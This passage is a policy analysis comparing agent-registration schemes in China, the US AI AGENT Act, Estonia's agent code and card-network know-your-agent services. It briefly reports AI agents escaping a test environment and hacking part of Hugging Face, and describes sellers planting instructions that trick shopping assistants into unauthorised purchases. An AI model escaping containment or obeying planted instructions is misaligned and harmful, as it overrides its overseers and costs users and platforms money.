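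Filing also affects market access. Yin and colleagues report that app stores have to verify that companion services comply before listing them, and the government could extend this requirement to agents. The draft measures of July would add a list of serious offenders whom the authorities could restrict or ban from providing internet services. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar quoted by CCTV News, hopes this will stop offenders from reopening under a new company name. Any registry that identifies only the company has this weakness, including most of those modelled on company law.

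China's regulation of agents is less centralized than its regulation of other AI. The CAC handles services and the industry ministry handles devices, while item 11 would give sector regulators a say over sensitive uses. Strict treatment for some agents and light treatment for others was still only a plan in the city of Beijing five months after the Opinions. Even though the city accounts for about a fifth of filed generative AI services, it promised in October only to "explore" tiered supervision of agents.

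### The case against it

The most serious objection is that filing serves political control as well as safety. The current test is whether a service could influence public opinion, and the review includes content moderation. Yin and colleagues note that the CAC is more cautious about products that rely on foreign-based services, partly because these often lack mechanisms to control sensitive content and promote "positive energy", the official term for uplifting material. Item 5 of the Opinions would require agents to act in line with "mainstream societal values". A registry that also made agents traceable could help fraud investigators, but could equally help officials find and shut down an agent that distributes criticism of the government.

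The test is also a poor measure of the harm an agent can do. A purchasing agent that works between two companies may never need filing because it has no public audience, although one mistake could cost its owner a lot of money. A chatbot that only discusses the news is far more likely to need filing. Item 11 would improve on this by taking into account the setting and the potential impact, provided that regulators say clearly which settings count.

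Filing takes time, which matters most to small firms. In February 2026 officials in Beijing said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A large company can prepare its documents while it finishes the product, but a start-up may have to delay its first sales. Local registration reduces the burden for firms that use a filed model, but it makes them dependent on the larger companies that own those models.

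The hardest problem is keeping entries up to date. Wu Hequan, an engineer quoted by Science and Technology Daily, says that agents keep learning and changing and may call on other agents, which makes them harder to supervise than apps and responsibility harder to assign. The CAC's latest announcement lists 133 new filings for September and October 2026 but a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing entries. Some updates may not count as changes under the rules, but more than one of those services probably changed in a way that would matter to someone relying on its entry.

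## The AI AGENT Act in the United States

China's internet regulator can enforce filing by taking unfiled services offline, whereas the AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, relies mainly on an incentive. Companies that run agents for consumers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, and large online platforms would then have to give those agents access.

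Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Its full title is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. The introduced bill seems to differ little from the draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate's catalogue record for S. 5051 gives the same length, 25 pages, and lists the same federal statutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarizes the introduced bill as having the same main provisions.

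### Access in exchange for registration

The draft gives every user of a large online platform the right to appoint an agent to shop, post content or change account settings there "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The definition covers consumer-facing communications, retail and information services, including social media, personal finance and AI services. The airline in the flight example would probably fall below the threshold and could still refuse agents. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) uses Amazon, which is above the threshold, as an example. If the traveller asked her assistant to order a suitcase from Amazon, Amazon would have to admit the assistant. If she used Amazon's own Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act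 in her interests rather than Amazon's.

Each large platform would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If its own agent had a better connection, the platform would have to offer competitors an equivalent one. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Warner's office, gives an agent that checks one price thousands of times an hour as an example of heavy use. An agent would never get more access than its user has.

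Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, traces the bill's access requirement to Carterfone, a 1968 decision that made American telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network. The closest current parallel is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with outside services and has proved difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. Warner's bill could be difficult to enforce too. A platform that opposes the rule can build an interface that is technically open but slow or awkward, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over what counts as equivalent.

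### What registering would involve

A "custodial user agent provider" would have to register. The term covers any entity that operates custodial user agents or offers them to others, such as a travel company. The laboratory that trained the model would not have to register unless it also offered an agent of its own.

The FTC may let operators register by self-attestation, meaning that they declare that they meet the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not settle whether the operator's agents may use the interface in the meantime. Warner's office justifies registration by pointing to Cambridge Analytica's app "This Is Your Digital Life", which it describes as malicious software posing as a tool for users. If access begins with the declaration, an operator of that kind could lie and have access to people's accounts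 for up to six months. Making everyone wait for the evaluation would prevent this, but a start-up might lose half a year of sales, and Warner's office has promised an environment "swift enough to approve innovative user services".

The draft also does not specify what an entry would contain or whether the public could read it. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), a press release from Warner's office, describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but under the draft's wording, operators register. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that operators would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, though the draft contains no such requirement.

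The act instructs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to find or write technical standards within 180 days of enactment. The standards would let a platform verify an agent's identity and registration status. They would also cover credentials that record what a user has allowed and that the user can revoke. A platform could therefore check whether the operator is registered and whether the customer sent the agent. The federal registry would not record purchases.

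### The duties owed to users

A registered operator's agents would owe their users a set of duties that Warner's office calls "fiduciary-like", after the duties that lawyers and trustees owe the people they act for. An agent must:

- protect the privacy and security of the user's data
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations
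- use the data only for the service the user asked for, and never for advertising, profiling or sale
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, in which case the other agent owes the same duties

No contract or terms of service can waive any of this.

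The draft places these duties on the software. Because software cannot pay a fine, a separate clause requires the operator to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and holds the operator responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. For example, an assistant that misreads a request and orders the wrong suitcase has broken its duty to follow the user's instructions, even if nobody was careless. The operator would probably be held responsible only if such mistakes kept happening or if it had done too little to prevent them.

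The duty to keep records would help a customer find out why an agent ordered forty suitcases, but it would do little for an investigator trying to trace a dishonest user. Only the user has a right to see the records, and the operator need not produce any that the user has told the agent to delete. A fraudster could therefore order the agent to erase its log.

### Certification, refusal and deregistration

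The FTC may recognise independent certification bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the duties and periodically assess whether operators follow them. An operator certified in good standing has a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so in a dispute the FTC would need evidence that the operator had not met its duties.

The draft bars a certification body that a single operator or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A body funded entirely by fees from the operators it certified would still qualify, as long as no single client paid more than half of its revenue. The rule would therefore not remove the incentive to skip advertised checks, as the website certifier TRUSTe often did.

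Platforms would do most of the daily enforcement. A platform may refuse an agent if its operator has not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer has withdrawn consent. It may also refuse an agent that fails the platform's own privacy and security standards, which it must file with the FTC for publication. In that case the platform must report the refusal to the FTC, explain it to the operator and allow time to fix the problem. The draft puts this period at 14 days, in brackets, a sign that the number was still provisional. The operator can appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it.

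The draft lets large platforms refuse unregistered operators but does not require them to. Warner's office writes that only registered agents would be able to use large platforms, but the draft places the obligation on operators, which must register before their agents use the interface. CyberScoop points out that the FTC could not stop a platform from dealing with operators that fall short of the standards. Most platforms would probably check registration anyway to limit fraud, though a platform that earned a commission on an unregistered agent's purchases would have a reason not to.

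The FTC could deregister an operator if the operator or one of its agents had violated the duties. The operator would then lose its guaranteed access to every large platform, and all its customers would lose their agents. The draft doesn't make clear how much misconduct the FTC would have to show, since one clause refers to an agent that "has violated" the duties while another attributes violations to the operator only when they form a pattern. It also has no rule to stop the owners of a deregistered company from registering a new one.

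The FTC could also seek fines, and would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. An operator that sold the shopping histories of 10,000 customers would face 10,000 violations. Users, platforms and agents could file complaints. The draft does not mention complaints from the suitcase seller or any other third party an agent had harmed.

### People who run their own agents

The draft's definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent only for herself. If the traveller ran free agent software on her laptop, she would have to register with the FTC before sending it through Amazon's interface. She would also owe herself the provider's duties to a user, including showing the records on request, and she could not waive those duties.

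The clause gives people who run their own agents the same right of access as a company's customers. Chan and colleagues had worried that such people might be locked out. Without the clause, an anonymous operator could also avoid registration by claiming that all its agents were private. The drawback is mostly administrative. Every registration requires an evaluation within 180 days, and if 100,000 hobbyists signed up, the FTC could do little more than check that their forms were complete. It could probably solve this by writing a much shorter form for them, since the draft lets it set the terms of self-attestation. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the introduced bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from other companies, so the bill is evidently not aimed mainly at self-run agents.

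### Agents that use the customer's own browser

The bill's incentive to register works only if operators want the access it offers. The bill has agents use a separate access route, where the platform can apply security rules written for agents and block one that misbehaves. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. An agent that uses the ordinary website does not need the separate route, and only operators whose agents use that route must register.

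Operators could also earn more by staying unregistered. A registered operator cannot use customers' data for advertising or profiling, and it risks fines for each affected user. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push operators towards subscriptions or flat fees. Warner's office thinks that advertising based on context could survive, and so could affiliate links, which pay an operator for sending customers to a shop, if the agent still puts the user first. Even so, an operator that gives its agent away and earns money from profiling would have good reason to keep the agent in the browser. The interface appeals most to operators that charge their users and have agents that platforms are already blocking.

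Platforms might close part of this gap themselves. The draft lets them refuse any "custodial user agent" whose operator has not registered, and it defines that term to cover any authorised software that deals with the platform for a user, however it connects. On that reading, Amazon could refuse any unregistered browser agent it managed to recognise, and registration would become a condition of entry by either route.

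Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far the mandated interface might give attackers new ways into a platform. Sellers may also write product pages to steer agents, and a malicious seller could plant instructions that trick an assistant into making an unauthorised purchase. Registration would identify the assistant's operator but not the seller who planted the instructions, and the bill has no rule on who bears the loss.

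### Can anybody audit a faithful agent?

Goodman mainly objects that the technology to verify compliance with the duties does not exist yet. She argues that the draft needs reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for users to withdraw consent, and better privacy and security controls than are now available. Models' explanations of their own reasoning are not reliable enough to serve as such records, and when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. She reads Warner's decision to publish a discussion draft first as a tacit admission that the technology is not ready.

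Part of the objection goes beyond the draft, which requires records of actions. Software can already log that an assistant ordered a suitcase at 10:42 for $180. But reasons matter for the duty of loyalty. If the assistant passed over a cheaper suitcase, the log would not show whether it misjudged the customer's taste or favoured a seller that pays the operator. Goodman also expects honest mistakes about what a customer wants to be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. A certification body could partly address this by giving an agent the same errand many times and checking whether it consistently favours sellers that pay the operator, though this would detect systematic bias better than a single disloyal act.

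Goodman responds to her own objection by arguing that a law that runs ahead of the technology can force it to catch up, if the government has the capacity to push for it. She cites earlier proposals for Congress and federal agencies to help build an independent auditing industry. Her argument is reasonable for logs and revocation, which mostly need common standards. It is more speculative for explanations of an agent's reasoning, where the difficulty is scientific. The timetable is also a problem, because platforms must document their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, while NIST has 180 days to produce the standards that those interfaces would presumably follow.

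### An FTC that answers to the president

Goodman's other objection is that parts of the bill, above all the registration requirement, may assume the FTC is more independent than it is. She bases this on *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. She doesn't describe the danger, but an administration could press the FTC to remove an operator it disliked, or to leave a friendly one alone.

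The draft would limit this somewhat, because the FTC could deregister an operator only for violating the duties and would have to overcome the presumption in favour of a certified one. But the FTC would also choose the certification bodies and write the deregistration procedure. An operator that a platform refuses can appeal to the FTC, but the draft provides no appeal for one that the FTC deregisters, which would presumably have to sue. Goodman does not answer this objection, and a clear right to a hearing before deregistration would be an easy improvement.

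### Other American proposals

Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a follow-up investigation described by Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident, but registration would not have prevented it, because the agents were not acting for any consumer and exploited software vulnerabilities instead of asking for access.

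A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require the most advanced models to undergo testing led by the National Security Agency before release. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet from Warner's office, says the bill would also create a public registry of frontier models. The registry would not list agents or the companies that run them.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed in September 2026, concerns agents inside networks. Warner's bill concerns agents that arrive at somebody else's platform on a customer's behalf, where the platform has to decide whether to admit them. The intelligence official Doug Cossa has called for digital IDs that would identify the agents themselves, whereas registration under Warner's bill identifies the company behind them.

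Warner's bill would override only state laws that are inconsistent with it, so a state could probably run its own registry for agents that contact people by telephone or deal with smaller shops. The bill would probably override a state law that barred an FTC-registered agent from a large platform.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 5051 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it. The Congressional Record (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. With less than a month left, it looks very unlikely to pass, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it under a new number to continue.

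Warner first introduced a similar bill, the ACCESS Act, in 2019. It would have let people appoint a trusted third party to manage their social media accounts. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2521* (2023) version had four co-sponsors, including the Republicans Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025) version had two. Both went to the same committee, and Congress passed neither. Other attempts to open up large platforms have also failed. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar have revived a bill against platforms that discriminate against outside services, after earlier versions died amid strong opposition from the technology industry. The platforms also have the most to lose from the AI AGENT Act, because they would have to open their services to competitors' agents even if few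 operators registered.

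## Estonia's agent code

Estonia's government wants to register the link between a person and the agent that acts for her, whereas Warner's bill would register the companies that run agents. On 12 November 2026 the Estonian cabinet approved a bill that would let people register an "agent code" in addition to the personal identification code that residents already have. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* explains that Estonians already use digital identities to vote, sign documents and read their medical and tax records. The government can build on this system, but the system also lets an agent with a person's login reach much more than one shop account.

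### From many agents to one

The plan came from Eesti.ai, an initiative Prime Minister Kristen Michal created in January 2026. Markus Villig, the founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, chairs its advisory board, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is a member. In June Michal backed the board's proposal for "AI ID codes". The government's press release, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), promised a way for agents to act for people, companies and organisations within defined limits. For example, an owner could let an agent view data but not change it, or make payments only up to a fixed sum. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, wrote that the codes are meant to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. The announcement gave no start date and, as ComplexDiscovery pointed out, left open who would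 pay for an agent's mistakes.

By October, Estonia had a draft law to amend the Public Information Act, which governs state databases and access to official information. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, sponsored the draft. She previously ran the e-Residency programme, which gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Other government bodies had 12 days to respond. According to Delovye Vedomosti's *Economy Minister Wants to Speed Up Law on AI Agents* (2026), practitioners, state institutions and lawyers had criticised the draft by 19 October, while other ministries had not commented.

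Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that no ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The only government body to approve it was the State Chancellery (also known as the Government Office), which had published the June announcement. The ministries' silence may not mean that they opposed the idea, since 12 days is a short time to review a new kind of state register.

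The plan had also shrunk. It would originally have let both people and companies register agents, and one person could have had several. Now only individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will assess how that works before going further. This keeps the trial manageable but excludes companies, which file far more paperwork with the state than most people do and probably have more use for agents. It also means that a person who uses one agent for taxes and another for shopping can register only one of them.

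The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. Delovye Vedomosti's *Government Approves Creation of a Code for AI Agents* (2026) reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR trick. The bill still needs approval from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, where bills normally go through three readings. Estonia holds parliamentary elections in March 2027, and the bill will lapse if the outgoing parliament has not passed it.

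### What the code is

In June, Michal called the proposal an "AI personal identification code", according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), which suggests that an agent would get its own number, as a resident does. Vahtras now says the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents their own identities. The agent code is therefore an extra code that belongs to a person. It marks actions that software takes for her, while her ordinary code marks the actions she takes herself.

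A shared register would store each agent code and its link to a person, so that authorities could check whom an agent is acting for. Daily Baltic's account of the draft mentions no entry for the agent's developer, its model or the company that runs it. It also mentions no list of permissions, although limits on what an agent may do were the main attraction of the June plan. If the register holds only the link, an official who looks up a code will learn whose agent it is, but not what that person allowed it to do, such as how much it may spend.

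The account also doesn't mention any duty on services to accept or check the code, which matters most for private companies. Vahtras argues for the bill by pointing out that people already use agents for tasks such as analysing emails and reviewing bank balances and mobile phone plans. She adds that agents can search for cheaper flights, buy a ticket and choose a seat, and that users may give them credit card details to do so, which creates a security risk. She concludes that agents need state regulation.

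The risk is real, but the code would do little to reduce it. A traveller could still give a registered agent her card number, and the agent could still leak it or overspend. The airline would benefit only if it could look up the code, but the register is reportedly meant to let authorities do so. Vahtras's argument is stronger for dealings with the state, because officials could read the register and, without a code, an agent would appear to be the person herself.

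### A tax return with and without the code

Suppose a teacher in Tartu earned €3,000 in rent last year and wants an agent to file her tax return.

Without a code, the teacher logs in to the tax authority's website with her ID card and lets the agent take over her browser. The agent can then open everything she can open there, including her earlier returns. If it enters €300 of rent instead of €3,000 and submits the form, the authority's log shows that she logged in and filed the return. The authority can't tell from the log whether the agent made a mistake or she tried to hide income. She could provide her chat history with the agent, but the authority couldn't easily verify it.

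With an agent code, the teacher first registers her agent, and the register links its code to her. The agent gives the code when it contacts the tax authority, which looks up the code, identifies the teacher and records that an agent filled in the return. She still owes the tax on the missing €2,700, but the record supports her explanation of how the mistake happened.

The second version requires more than the code. The tax authority has to build a way for agents to log in as agents, know whether the teacher let the agent submit the return or only fill it in, and have proof that the program presenting the code is hers. Otherwise, the agent will keep using her login and the log will look the same as it does now.

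Even a working system would leave doubt about who did what. An entry in the register proves only that the teacher registered a code, not that a particular program filed a particular return or that she had asked it to. She could enter the €300 herself through the agent's entrance and blame the software. If a return arrives without an agent code, the authority cannot conclude that a person filled it in, since the agent may have used her browser. Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Code for AI*, considers it harder to establish who authorised an action than whether AI was involved. The code mainly addresses whether AI was involved, and is reliable for that only when the user is honest.

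### Cybernetica's eleven pages

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. It recommended that ministries withhold their approval.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication, to prove that it is the registered agent, and a way to sign documents. Both would have to be about as secure as the ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, which Estonians use to log in and sign. Cybernetica developed the technology behind Smart-ID, so it knows the problem better than most but also has a commercial interest in strict signing requirements.

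Ansper's main warning is that the code could lower overall security. To impersonate someone with an ID card, a thief needs both the card and its PIN codes. An agent in a data centre cannot hold a card or memorise a PIN, so it needs a digital key on a server, which an attacker might copy without anyone noticing. If a service accepts that key in place of the card, and the owner has given the agent broad authority, the attacker does not need the card.

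How far this applies depends on what services do with the code. If they treat it only as a label that doesn't grant access, it cannot make logging in less secure. Vahtras's statement that the code gives an agent no identity of its own suggests this use. But according to Delovye Vedomosti, the government also wants to guarantee that an agent's actions are secure, controllable and linked to a specific person. A label does not control anything, and it links an action to a person only if the service can tell who is using it. To achieve the full aim, services would have to let agents log in with the code and some kind of key, and then they would need the protections that Ansper describes.

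The comparison with an ID card is also slightly unfair to the government, because many people who use agents today do not keep their card and their agent separate. The teacher who hands over a logged-in browser gives up most of the card's protection. An agent with a weaker key that could only read her income data and prepare a draft would be safer. Ansper's warning concerns broad authority, so the limits promised in June would be the best answer to it. Allowing only one agent per person reduces the number of keys that could be lost, but it does not limit what someone could do with a stolen one.

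It is unclear how much the text changed between the consultation and the cabinet's approval less than a month later. Narrowing the scheme and promising to assess it before expanding it reduce the harm a mistake could do, but they do not give agents a secure way to log in or sign.

### The pilot project on public services

Some of what is missing may come from a separate project of the Estonian Information System Authority, the agency responsible for the state's shared digital systems. The agency's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. The agent code initiative deals with how a person gives an agent authority, while Reason Reserve deals mainly with how a public institution verifies that authority and records what the agent did.

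The project separates three permissions that a single login combines: reading information, taking actions such as submitting an application, and approving or signing. Granting one should not automatically grant another. The teacher could let her agent fetch her income data and fill in the return, and the tax authority would wait for her to check the figures and sign with her own card. She might notice the missing zero. If she signed without looking, the log would record the mistake as hers, and she would be legally responsible for it. The agent would need no signature of its own, so one of Ansper's conditions would no longer apply to this kind of task.

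Reason Reserve will also examine whether Estonia's existing systems can do the job. One of them, Pääsuke, already manages who may represent whom in connected services. If it could treat an agent as another kind of representative, with its own limits and an end date, the state might not need much of a new register. The project plans to test one complete service process before settling its detailed design. So if parliament passes the agent code bill this winter, people could have codes well before most public bodies know how to check what an agent may do.

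### What the state could learn

The register itself would hold little that the state does not already know. It would affect privacy mainly through services' own logs, where the same code would appear next to everything the person's agent did. If the teacher's agent files her taxes, books a medical appointment and applies for a building permit, anyone who can search all three logs can list the tasks she leaves to software. Chan and colleagues' concern about an ID that leaves a trail like a browser cookie applies here, but in this case the state holds the record linking the trail to a name.

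Estonia's personal codes already allow this kind of matching between public databases, so the additional loss of privacy is fairly small. The agent code would also reveal that an agent was involved. A tax office could inspect returns by agents more often, which might be sensible if agents make more mistakes, or a benefits office could treat an application as less sincere because software wrote it. People who expect such treatment would have a reason not to register their agents and to let them use their owners' logins instead, which would defeat the purpose of the code.

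The loss of privacy would be larger if private companies could read the register. A shop that now knows a customer only by an email address could use the code her agent presents to find out her legal identity. Limiting access to authorities avoids this but makes the code much less useful to the airlines in Vahtras's example. A company could manage with less information, such as confirmation that a real person has registered the agent, without her name.

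A separate draft amendment to the same Act would add one safeguard by requiring state databases to connect to the data tracker, a tool on the state portal that shows people who has consulted their data (explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, 14 July 2026). If the agent register counted as one of these databases, the teacher could see which official had looked up her code and ask why. But the draft is also meant to make government data less fragmented and easier to use, which would make it easier to combine the logs in which her code appears.

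## Commercial know-your-agent services in payments and fraud prevention

Estonia reportedly intends its agent register for public authorities, so an airline that wants to know whose agent is using its checkout would still have to rely on private companies. These companies sell their checks mainly to the payments industry.

Companies that sell know-your-agent services promise protection against fraud, but they are also fixing a problem that older fraud protection created. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) quotes Lev Brodsky, the technology chief of the payments firm FinteqHub, as saying that defences against automated attacks now hold back honest agents. A shop that can recognise honest agents can stop turning their owners away.

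### Who sells what

Mastercard announced its enrolment scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Mastercard says agents must register and pass verification before they can make payments for their users. Visa followed in October 2025 with the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. Ant International, the overseas arm of the Chinese group behind Alipay, has an equivalent for digital wallets called the Agentic Mobile Protocol. All three companies earn money from the payments they handle, so they have a strong interest in agents paying by card or wallet.

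Trulioo, Sumsub, Prove and Skyfire are among the firms that tie an agent to a verified person or business. *What is Know Your Agent (KYA)?*, a guide from the identity technology vendor Entrust, describes a process in which the customer organisation gives each agent a lasting identity bound to a verified owner, records who is responsible for creating, updating and retiring it, and monitors whether it stays within its limits. A bank could use this process for its own staff's agents and for agents from outside. The weakness of identity firms is that they may know the owner well but never see the payment.

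Some fraud-prevention firms check web traffic for approved agents. Cloudflare, which manages automated visitors for millions of websites, works with both Visa and Mastercard, so it can look for an approved agent's credential before a request reaches the shop. The card networks also score transactions themselves, and Visa says its fraud system examines more than 500 attributes of each one. In September 2026, Visa and Mastercard both released products for managing the risks of agents, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

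### From enrolment to dispute

Suppose the traveller again wants a seat to Lisbon on Friday for less than €200, and the travel company has chosen Mastercard's scheme.

The travel company first enrols its assistant. Fourez (2025), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that Mastercard verifies each agent and gives it a unique identifier before letting it pay on the network, but does not explain what the verification covers. Visa vets agents for "trust and reliability", but an executive interviewed by VentureBeat at the launch did not give the criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval. At this point only the network has examined the travel company, so the airline has to rely on the network's result.

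The traveller then adds her card and sets limits. In its explanation of the process, the payments company Eco lists a maximum spend, permitted types of merchant and an expiry date. PYMNTS reports in *Mastercard and PayPal Make Trust the Core of Agentic Commerce* that customers in a pilot with PayPal authorise their agents with a passkey, a login that typically uses a phone's fingerprint or face recognition. Mastercard next issues an "agentic token", a substitute for the card number that carries the limits. Her bank verified her identity when she opened the account, and the passkey shows that somebody who can unlock her phone gave the approval. These limits can restrict the agent to spending up to €200 with airlines until tonight, but they cannot specify Lisbon, or this Friday rather than the next.

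When the assistant reaches the airline's site, it signs each request with a secret key so that the airline can confirm who sent it and that nobody has altered it. Under Visa's protocol, the assistant would also indicate whether it had come to browse or to buy, and could send data about the customer and her card. *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the description that accompanies Visa's sample code, lists loyalty numbers, email addresses and telephone numbers among the details an agent may pass on if the customer consents. An airline needs most of these anyway, but a shop selling her one book does not, and a customer who consents once may not notice how often her assistant shares them.

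The airline now has to look up the assistant in the network's registry of approved agents. A content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that relays traffic between a website and its visitors, would often do this on the airline's behalf. Visa and Mastercard both advertise that merchants need to write little or no code. The airline then relies on Cloudflare to carry out the check and on the card network to maintain its list properly, without verifying anything itself. A successful check shows that the assistant is on the list and that the request is recent and meant for the airline's site. Visa goes further and claims that the merchant can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". But if a malicious web page had tricked the assistant into buying something else, the assistant would still present a valid credential.

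To pay, the assistant enters a one-time code in the airline's ordinary card form. Mastercard compares the payment with the traveller's limits and scores it for fraud, using signals such as the agent's identity and how recently she gave consent. Her bank also has to recognise that an agent made the purchase. An opinion article in American Banker warns that banks that cannot do this may approve payments on weaker evidence and suffer more fraud. It mentions a service that the financial software company FIS launched in January 2026 to give banks KYA data alongside card details.

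The assistant booked the wrong Friday, for €190. Every check succeeded because none of them covered the date. Mastercard's scheme can help here by giving the merchant a record of what Fourez calls purchase intent data, including the basket's contents, the spending limit and the period in which the permission was valid. If the traveller approved a basket that showed the wrong date, the mistake is partly hers. If she approved only a budget, the record shows that the assistant stayed within it, but not whether it followed her instructions.

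Loosemore calls this the awkward case for merchants and banks, which face chargebacks (reversals of card payments) when an agent acts within its authority but against its user's intent. Visa's executive gave VentureBeat no specifics on how the company would handle such disputes. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, said it was unclear who would have to correct a purchase an agent had hallucinated, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*. Who bears the loss depends on payment law and the networks' rules, which a successful check does not change.

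Mastercard has since added a specification called Verifiable Intent, which creates a record linking the customer's identity, her instructions and what the agent did. AlgeriaTech's *The Infrastructure Problem Behind AI Shopping* reports commitments from Google, IBM and the payments companies Fiserv and Checkout.com, among others. This is the most useful addition for the traveller whose assistant got the wrong Friday, but only if the assistant records her exact instruction, and an assistant that misread "Friday" could just as easily record the misreading.

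### Three schemes compared

| | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay | Ant International Agentic Mobile Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of registration | An agent, with its own key | An agent, plus a token linking it to one cardholder | An agent, with a certificate of what it may do |
| What the scheme verifies about the operator | Meets Visa's standards for "trust and reliability"; criteria not given at launch | Registration and verification of the agent; little detail on the operator | A link to a validated operator or owner is part of the plan shared with Visa and Mastercard |
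| Whether it verifies the user | The agent can pass on data that identify the customer | Yes, when she enrols her card and approves the agent | Probably through her wallet account |
| Who can consult the list | Merchants and their web providers | Merchants can recognise approved agents, usually through their web providers | Probably wallet and payment partners |
| How an agent is removed | Presumably Visa withdraws its key | Presumably Mastercard stops accepting its tokens | A poor trust rating can reduce its autonomy; removal is unclear |

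Ant International describes its Agent Trust Rating as a dynamic tool that determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets. This is a sensible alternative to a list that an agent is either on or off, because a new agent could start with small purchases and be allowed larger ones as its rating rises. But the company calls the mechanism proprietary, so an operator whose agent's rating falls may struggle to find out why.

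None of the three schemes seems to register individual running copies of an agent, so removing a product because one copy was hijacked would stop all the others too. Mastercard's network could instead cancel only the affected customer's token. Visa's protocol includes a session identifier in each request, which should at least help an investigator find the copy responsible.

### Adoption

Most of the companies' announcements are of partnerships or pilots. Visa agreed in June 2026 to bring its agent payments into OpenAI's models, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. Fiserv is building Mastercard's framework into its merchant platform, although PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* calls agent-driven commerce "nascent". In June 2026, the first production-grade agent transaction ran entirely on banking systems,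 according to GFTN's *Agentic Commerce*, the programme of a November conference. According to the programme, there are at least half a dozen competing protocols, and the platforms that process agents' transactions have not converged on any of them.

In one pilot of these checks, Visa worked with BILL, which runs financial software for businesses, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect payments. Agents start and complete payments of invoices the buyer has already approved, and Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agents. In another, an agent of the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and requested currency trades when the balance required them. The bank's agent verified the identity and authority of Hyundai's agent, checked the request against a mandate Hyundai had signed in advance, and then carried out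 the trade, passed it to a person or refused it.

These are easier cases than the flight. Purchases between businesses often recur and already follow rules such as approved suppliers and budget limits, as Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a September 2026 speech reported in *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026). Hyundai and J.P. Morgan also knew each other before any agent was involved, whereas an airline deals with strangers. J.P. Morgan has so far tested only one agent dealing with one other, and plans to test one-to-many transactions later. Daly judges the pilots to be far from the point where agents choose vendors, negotiate and pay on their own.

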